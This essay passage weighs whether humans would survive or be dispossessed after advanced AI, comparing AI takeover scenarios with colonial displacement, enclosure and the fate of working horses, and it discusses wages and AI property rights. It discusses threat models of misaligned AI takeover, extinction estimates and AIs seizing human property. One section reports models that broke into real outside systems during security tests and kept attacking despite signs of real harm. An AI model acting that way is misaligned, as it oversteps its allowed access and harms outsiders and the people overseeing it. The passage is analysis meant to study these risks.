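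Sheep farmers outbid Highland tenants for land in much the same way, and neither the farmers nor the people who bought the wool needed to wish the tenants harm.

Voters could demand that governments step in, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments would become less willing to listen. States have relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend their rights. A state that got most of its money from taxing AI profits would depend on its citizens much less. AI companies could also spend part of their wealth on changing laws and public opinion.

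*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that this is a separate danger. It treats the idea as a useful way of looking at two other dangers: a few people gaining too much power, and misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from what their makers or users intended. It argues that no proposed scenario in which all humans lose power without misaligned AI is as plausible as a deliberate seizure of power. It does say that one scenario deserves some consideration, in which AIs are moderately misaligned but don't seek power.

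This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, because if AIs reliably obeyed their owners, at least the owners would keep theirs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would push companies and governments to rely less on people even if each AI followed its designers' intentions. The disagreement may matter little for people who own no AI. English landowners stayed firmly in control during enclosure, and many commoners still lost access to land.

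### What it would cost to spare humans

A common reply to Soares is that a vast AI civilisation could keep humans alive using very little of its resources. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in a comment on Soares's post, guessing that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. AIs that developed as fast as they could would wreck the human habitat and kill many people along the way, but he thought that keeping the Earth livable would delay them by closer to a month than a year.

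Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People willingly spend far more on protecting the environment, respecting gods and many other things. If AIs cared about humans even slightly, that concern would outweigh the tiny gain from killing them.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates that sparing humans would probably take well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. The share is so small because AIs could keep spreading through the universe for billions of years, and a one-month delay is only about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruined the planet would take even fewer resources than preserving the Earth, so people might survive but lose their land.

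*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humanity will probably survive, but with only a sliver of the available resources. It argues in part that irrelevance protects people. Farm animals and conquered peoples suffered because others were extracting something from them, but superintelligent AIs would need nothing from humans and so would lack that reason to mistreat them. The treatment of rubber collectors in the Putumayo fits this argument.

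But the argument holds only if AIs have at least some concern for humans. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the French businessman Bernard Arnault. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, but he won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Similarly, an AI that would give up very little by sparing humans would still need a reason to spare them.

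Yudkowsky also doubts that people could keep their sunlight by trading with AIs. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the stronger one may gain more by taking the other's land. He notes that Europeans in the Americas didn't necessarily find Native people's labour more profitable than their land.

### When a little concern is not enough

Soares and Christiano disagree most about how likely AIs are to care about humans at all. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks that preferences form in messy ways and that an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. Soares accepts that an AI might care about something like humans, but expects it to change them to suit its own tastes, much as a person who loves nature might want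 to redesign it so that wild animals didn't suffer.

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about an 85 per cent chance that they had at least slight concern for humans. He includes cases where an AI spares humans because somebody else, perhaps an alien civilisation, would reward it for doing so. A reader who commented on his notes put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Nobody has data that could settle the question, so these estimates mainly show how widely informed people disagree.

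Greenblatt also sees a chance of about 20 per cent that AI would care slightly about humans, but not enough to save them. An AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay. It might also never get round to saving humans, as organisations neglect easy tasks that matter little to them.

Competition between AIs could discourage even a short delay to protect humans. Suppose two rival groups of AIs each double their industry every year. If one pauses its growth for a month, it ends up about 6 per cent smaller than the other. If they double every month instead, the same pause leaves it half the other's size. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Settlers faced similar pressure, because a farmer who left a spring to the San might lose it to another farmer.

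Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die, and the chance of human extinction would be one in four. He puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15 per cent, and through AIs wanting to kill people at 4 per cent. On his estimates, incidental harm is a greater danger than deliberate killing, as it probably was for many foragers.

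AI systems have already harmed outsiders while pursuing a task, though on a small scale. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to cause harm to finish the task. It found no sign of any other goal.

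Anthropic then reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

These incidents are weak evidence about how the models behave in ordinary use, because the models had been told to attack something in the tests. The incidents also did not involve competition for land or energy. But they show that an AI can recognise a possible harm to others and carry on anyway to finish its task.

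### Where the comparison with colonised peoples breaks down

The most important difference is that humans build AI, whereas the San had no say in what the trekboers wanted. People can try to give AI systems goals that include human welfare, and can decide not to build systems they don't know how to control. Soares illustrates what such goals could achieve with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived but which survive because some people enjoy having them around. He thinks an AI that felt this way about humans wouldn't kill them, but that nobody yet knows how to build one.

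AI companies also train their models on huge amounts of human writing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this could leave AIs with about as much regard for humanity as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them was safe and took few resources. A commenter objects that humans have treated Indigenous peoples and endangered species badly, so an AI that learned from humans might be no kinder. Human writing includes settlers' arguments for extermination as well as those of the missionaries and officials who opposed them. Training on it makes some concern for humans more likely, but doesn't determine how much weight an AI would give that concern when it conflicted with other goals.

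Humans also start with nearly all the power. They control the world's land, mines, power stations and armies, and today's AI systems can't run for long without people. Many colonised peoples outnumbered the first settlers but couldn't decide how many more ships would leave Europe, whereas humans today can decide how many data centres to build. This advantage may not last, just as the strength that won Māori a treaty didn't, so people would have to use their power over AI while they still had it.

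Another difference makes the human position worse. Settlers drank the same water and breathed the same air as the people they displaced, so they needed the country to stay habitable, while machines might not need it to. Greenblatt mentions that unchecked industrial expansion could boil the oceans.

The Khoikhoi and English labourers survived by working for whoever took over the land. People couldn't do this if AI did every job more cheaply. An industry that covered most of the planet would also leave few deserts, hills or deep forests as refuges.

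## Whether wages, ownership or property rights would protect humans

Some economists doubt that people could become economically irrelevant, even if AI were better at every job. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. It works because a party that spends time on one job can't spend that time on another.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses a horse and a tractor to explain comparative advantage and its limits. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). The tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre means forgoing 5 ton-miles of transport with the horse but 10 with the tractor, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing even though the tractor ploughs faster.

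Suppose a farmer has three acres to plough each day and hires out any spare capacity for transport.

| What the horse does | Acres the tractor ploughs | Ton-miles moved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the farmer keeps no horse | 3 | 20 |
| Hauls goods | 3 | 25 |
| Ploughs one acre | 2 | 30 |

The horse is most useful at the plough, where it adds 10 ton-miles a day. But if those 10 ton-miles are worth less than the cost of feeding and looking after the horse, the farmer is better off without it. Comparative advantage shows which job a horse should do if the farmer has one, but it doesn't guarantee that the horse will earn enough to cover its upkeep.

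People also have to earn enough to live on. One reader of Tabarrok's *What about the horses* (2025), an essay on AI and wages, described a "biologically-imposed minimum wage" of about 100 watts, roughly the power a human body uses. If an AI could do the same work on 10 watts, an employer could run ten of them on the energy that keeps one person alive.

Land could raise this minimum much further. The world has roughly 1,800 square metres of cropland per person. If sunlight there averages 170 watts per square metre and solar panels turn a fifth of it into electricity, that area could supply about 60 kilowatts, enough for 6,000 such AIs. Anyone renting the land to grow food would have to match what the AIs' owners would pay. This is only an illustration, and the competition would matter mainly once cheaper sites such as deserts had filled up. But it shows how people could always have work and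 still be unable to afford food.

### Economists on both sides

Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), writes that in every standard economic model of automation, the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. Wages need not fall too, because the economy may grow faster than the share shrinks.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by the research group Epoch AI, argues that if AGIs could fully replace workers, competition could push wages down to the cost of running an AGI, which would probably be less than a human needs to survive. Epoch AI thinks new technology might hold wages up for a while by making workers more productive, but expects this to become harder as progress slows.

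In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) is more hopeful. He points out that demand for human labour would vanish only if nothing people bought involved human work at any stage. When AI makes one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, which may need workers. Americans spent most of their money on goods in 1929 but now spend about two thirds on services, where a larger share of spending goes to employees.

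Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy and that human labour makes up at least 30 per cent of the value of the rest. Workers would then receive at least 4.5 per cent of all income (0.15 × 0.30). American workers now receive about 60 per cent, so at that minimum the economy would have to grow more than 13-fold to return their total pay to its current level. The 15 per cent is also an assumption, and it is unclear whether AI would leave anything close to that share.

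Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects workers to keep earning wages by moving into a "relational sector", where buyers value something partly because a human provided it. Albrecht describes experiments in which people learned that others could not buy the same artwork. This raised the value they put on it by 44 per cent if a human had made it, but only 21 per cent if AI had.

Trammell doubts that such tastes would keep labour's share high. In Albrecht's summary of his argument, AI would keep inventing products that compete with human ones, just as new soft drinks cut the original Coca-Cola's market share from 50 per cent to under 20 per cent. Going to a concert also takes time that people could spend on something AI had made more enjoyable.

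The shift to services happened when machines could do few of them, so it is weak evidence about AI that could do nearly all of them. The experiments are more relevant, but they show only that people will pay extra for human work if they have money to spend. If wages collapsed, that money would have to come from property or the state. Dillon reaches a similar conclusion in *On comparative advantage and AGI*. New jobs may appear, but no economic law guarantees that there will be enough of them or that they will pay enough to live on.

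### Why people disagree about horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in 1966, after engines had replaced most working horses. For more than a century before that, people had wrongly predicted that technology would make horses unnecessary. A horse could pull 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, yet canals didn't reduce the overall demand for horses. The railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily coaches from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses then carried goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

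Motor vehicles could do nearly all the work horses did, and by 1960 the American horse population was 85 per cent below its peak. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this didn't save the horses, because they also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

Tabarrok gives three reasons why people should do better than horses did. Engines were better than horses by a similar margin at almost every job, whereas AI's advantage over people varies widely between tasks. Unlike horses, people can use new technology to become more productive. People also own the AIs, so they can spend the profits on things that other people make.

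The first two reasons show that human work might remain useful, but not that it would pay enough to live on. AI workers are also easy to copy. A reader of Tabarrok's essay estimated that raising a human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another AI takes about 20 minutes. Tabarrok accepts that capable robots could make machines closer to perfect substitutes for people. He worries mostly that robots will improve while AI's intelligence stalls, which he thinks is unlikely. But the two could also improve together.

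His third reason is stronger, because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. Horses owned nothing and had no say in how many foals farmers bred. Relatively few displaced horses went to slaughter before the late 1940s, so their numbers probably fell mainly because farmers stopped replacing them. People who owned shares or land could live on the income even if their own work was worthless, provided nobody took their property.

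### Trading with ants

People who expect a superintelligence to disregard humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* cites the researcher Katja Grace's argument that this is mainly because people can't talk to ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, and a million of them would eat only about $3 worth of sugar a day. People might also pay ants to stay out of the house if the ants could understand the offer. AIs can talk to humans, so this obstacle to trade wouldn't exist.

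People would stop paying ants to clean pipes if a machine did it for less. Grace notes that ants can do things humans can't, while humans may eventually have no such skills to offer AIs. The ants might still be able to bargain by agreeing to leave their land if people promised not to poison them, but foragers who fled from armed settlers similarly gave up their land to avoid being harmed.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that humans and AIs would gain more from trade than from war. Assadi points out that they assume AIs would still want to buy human labour. An AI that cared only about finding prime numbers, for instance, might use every computer chip for that and pay people to maintain its servers. The arrangement would last only while chips were scarce and human workers cost less than robots.

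### The fear of being next

Assadi also wants AIs to have property rights, but he intends his argument to hold even if human labour becomes worthless. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He expects humans to end up as rentiers, living on income from property rather than work. He thinks AIs that owned property would leave human property alone, because taking it would make their own less secure.

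Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Americans have some concern for Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because seizing Alaskans' property would make every other owner fear being next. People would then work and invest less, so even those who took the property would have less to buy.

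His historical example is Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized grain and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. He said in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who produced the country's food and goods, so the example is a poor test of what happens when the victims produce nothing.

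Assadi doesn't think AIs would need to like humans or share their values to respect property rights. Foragers usually share their meat and have little private property, so he concludes that secure property comes from the need to coordinate, not from human nature. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could earn money and buy them. If it couldn't overthrow everyone by itself, it might get more paperclips by obeying the law than by rebelling.

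In the displacement condition, the fear of being next would add to N, the penalty for taking someone's land. Suppose, for illustration, that AIs own property worth 90 and humans own property worth 10. Taking all the human property would leave the AIs with 100, so they gain from the theft unless it raises their own risk of losing everything by more than 10 percentage points. If humans own only 1 out of 100, an increase of just over one percentage point would deter them. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest when humans own little compared with AIs, although a wider economic collapse would discourage theft in either case.

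Assadi has a second argument for AI property rights. If AIs could keep their wages, companies would recover their training costs only from AIs that chose to pay them back. Developers would then have a stronger commercial reason to give AIs the goals they intended. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, replied that a company able to train an AI to give up its wages could probably train it to do anything else the company wanted. Assadi agreed that property rights would be largely pointless if companies could keep that control forever, but he expects AIs' values to drift and wants the law to protect people when that happens.

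### The conditions Assadi sets

Assadi's argument holds only if there are many AIs. A single AI that could do everything for itself would have nobody to fear and no need for an economy. Some researchers think such an AI could emerge if AI began improving its own software at an accelerating pace. Assadi gives this only a 5 to 10 per cent chance, mainly because the supply of chips could not grow fast enough to keep up.

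He also expects AIs to enter the economy gradually because their abilities are uneven. In early 2026, when he was writing, leading models could beat most professional programmers in coding contests but struggled to book a flight. He predicts a long period in which AIs work with people and come to rely on human law. The faster AI's weak spots disappear, the shorter that period would be.

The AIs would also have to share a legal system with humans from the start. Assadi compares AIs and humans to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may not understand Amazon's contracts or software, but both operate under the same property law, and Amazon doesn't take his ice cream.

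Finally, the AIs must not be so good at cooperating that they can act as a single agent. Assadi thinks they would still hide information from each other and find it hard to make binding promises. They might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one side could secretly build in a way to cheat.

Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent even if governments followed his advice. He thinks the risk might be twice as high without AI property rights.

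### Could AIs take property only from the useless?

Filan's main objection is that AIs could clearly distinguish those who did useful work from those who didn't. They could then take everything from humans without alarming each other, because each working AI would know that the others needed its work.

Assadi replied that AIs that are useful today will eventually become obsolete. When newer models replaced it, an AI that had saved its wages would be in the same position as the humans, so it would not want to set a precedent for taking property from those who no longer worked.

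This is a good answer if AIs expect to outlive their usefulness and care what happens to them afterwards. Filan pointed out that a developer would prefer AIs that didn't want to retire. An AI might also expect upgrades to keep it useful. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, but Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, since developers could design them for it.

The most advanced AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined that they did 60 per cent of the work, less capable AIs did 40 per cent, and humans did none. Assadi thought the less capable AIs might go on strike if the leading ones robbed humans, for fear of being robbed next. Filan answered that the leading AIs could destroy the less capable ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs facing an attack might destroy the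 computers their attackers wanted. He added that an economy would still need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs.

Filan also asked why humans don't spare pigs in the hope of setting a good example for future AIs. Assadi replied that animals don't respect each other's lives either, and that until recently few people had thought about more powerful beings coming after them. He added that AIs would know from the start that better AIs were coming. His reply is plausible, but most people who worry about AI still eat meat, so foreseeing a stronger successor doesn't always change behaviour.

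Even a rule that nearly every AI respected could fail if one broke it and others then did the same. Filan suggested, for illustration, that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a seizure. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one seizure would be 39 per cent with 100 AIs and 92 per cent with 500. Assadi's argument relies on there being many AIs, but this would also mean more possible thieves. He hopes the other AIs would stop them, but somebody would have to take on the burden of doing so.

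### What happened to other property owners

Assadi argues that taking everything from a weaker people has been rare and usually unprofitable. He considers Tasmania the most plausible exception and attributes it to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system. In his account, nobody could negotiate with the Tasmanians because they had no authorities, and the survivors gradually died out on what he called Baffin Island.

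Several of these details are wrong. The colony's governor did reach an agreement with an Aboriginal leader, most survivors went to Flinders Island (Baffin Island is in the Canadian Arctic), and Aboriginal Tasmanians have living descendants. The gap in technology also can't explain the timing, because it was just as wide during the 14 fairly quiet years before sheep farming began to grow rapidly. Tasmania wasn't unique either, since settlers in Victoria, Queensland and at the Cape also drove foragers from nearly all their land.

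Assadi blames the removal of the Cherokee on Andrew Jackson's racism and on the government's failure to keep settlers out. He thinks Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy was more rational. Under it, Native people would take up modern farming, give up most of their land in what he calls a "semi-coerced" sale, and keep the rest. But Jefferson expected them to become American citizens or move west, not to keep permanent, self-governing territories. And when the Cherokee took up farming, Georgia's settlers became more determined to remove them.

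Assadi argues that Jackson's policy was irrational because other Native nations stopped trusting the United States and fought harder. That may have made later wars more expensive. But the planters and investors who most wanted the land profited from Cherokee removal, while taxpayers bore much of the cost. Other owners evidently didn't fear for their own property, since Northern and foreign investors bought shares and bonds that financed settlement.

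Assadi also notes that the Mongols did not take everything in China, that some Aztec royals became Spanish nobles, and that Indian princes kept lands under British rule. In each case the conquerors needed the local people. Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser whom Assadi mistakes for a Mongol nobleman, is said to have talked the Mongols out of turning northern China into pasture by explaining how much tax its farmers could pay. Conquered people can keep some property when they are useful, but AIs would have no such reason to spare humans who produced nothing.

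The Osage in the 1920s are a closer match for the future Assadi describes, because they lived on oil income under the same courts as their white neighbours. They kept their title to the oil, which supports his view that secure property can protect people who don't need to work. But owning the oil did not stop guardians and neighbours from stealing or killing for the money. White Oklahomans had little reason to fear similar treatment, because the guardianship rules applied to people of Osage ancestry.

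Japan's land reform is a harder case for Assadi, because the landlords who lost their property belonged to the same nation and legal system as everyone else. Under American occupation after the Second World War, the government compulsorily bought land from landlords at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless, then sold it to the tenants. Tenants farmed nearly half of Japan's agricultural land before the reform and about a tenth afterwards. Owners of other property kept investing, and the economy grew rapidly in the following decades. They may have seen the reform as a one-off measure by an occupying power, but it still suggests that a society can take property from one kind of rentier without destroying confidence in property rights generally.

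### Owners whose share keeps shrinking

Humans could keep all their property and still lose most of their economic power. Landowning aristocrats dominated Europe's economies and governments before the Industrial Revolution, but factories, mines and railways then created new fortunes, many of which went to newcomers. Within 100 to 200 years the aristocrats had lost their dominance, even in countries where nobody confiscated their estates.

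Human owners might become poorer relative to AIs for similar reasons. The best investments may be in new kinds of businesses that outsiders don't understand or can't buy into. AIs that run companies will know more about those companies than the human shareholders do, and may be able to keep some of the profits. If AIs can own what they earn, they can invest it and earn more.

Suppose humans start with all the world's wealth, and newcomers capture 20 per cent of the new wealth each time the total doubles. The rest goes to existing owners in proportion to what they already have. Humans' share then falls by a tenth with each doubling, to 35 per cent after ten doublings and 12 per cent after 20. By then total wealth would be about a million times larger, and humans would have about 127,000 times their original wealth.

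Being richer would not help people buy more of something in fixed supply, such as land on Earth. Tenants would have to outbid others to stay in their homes, but people who owned their homes and farms outright would not, unless taxes rose with the value of the land. Most people own little land and few shares, so many could be in trouble even if humans as a group were extremely rich.

Many heirs of the British aristocracy are still wealthy, which suggests that a class can lose its dominance and still live very well. But Britain's landowners were luckier than those who lost their estates to revolution, land reform or conquest. Political power had often protected those estates until then. If human voters and governments lost control over AI, human shareholders might struggle to enforce their ownership.

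### Who counts as a winner

In a debate on the online forum LessWrong, one participant cited English enclosure as a warning that an elite can impoverish most of a country while the economy carries on as usual. Another answered that England later led the Industrial Revolution, which eventually raised living standards for every class, and that such reforms usually create more winners than losers. The first replied that his claim was "we won't be fine", and that better lives for other people later were no comfort to those who had lost their way of life. He added that with AI, the winners might be a trillion AIs and a handful of humans.

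Both had a point, though the first exaggerated how many people enclosure ruined. Many farm labourers had no common rights to lose, and enclosure probably did raise output. But ordinary workers saw little of the gain for decades, and they eventually shared in it because employers in a growing economy needed their labour. If AI did all the work, people who lost their land or savings could not recover by selling their labour. Total output could then grow enormously without any of the gains reaching them or their descendants.

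Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, argue that AI could start excluding people well before it can do every job. They focus on the Global South, their term for poorer regions with little control over important technologies. If AI systems decide who gets loans, insurance and contracts, they will tend to favour people whose identity, transactions and work they can check in digital records. A street trader with no such records might be refused a loan, sell less as a result, and then have even less evidence for the next application. English cottagers had a similar problem when they couldn't prove a legal right to the fuel they gathered.

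In Lechuga López and Lara's worst case, AI removes the need for large human populations. Poor countries would matter mainly for their land and natural resources, which companies could extract with little local help. They think a milder version is more likely, in which AI mostly benefits people who are already well off and informal workers slowly lose access to the wider economy. Wealthy people in poor countries would probably keep their access. The paper sets out a hypothesis and does not measure how often AI systems exclude people.

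Lechuga López and Lara call this a shift from exploitation to exclusion, because they think colonialism depended on human labour. It did in the Putumayo, where a company needed people to collect its rubber. It depended on labour much less in Tasmania and Queensland, where settlers wanted the land and had little use for the people living on it.
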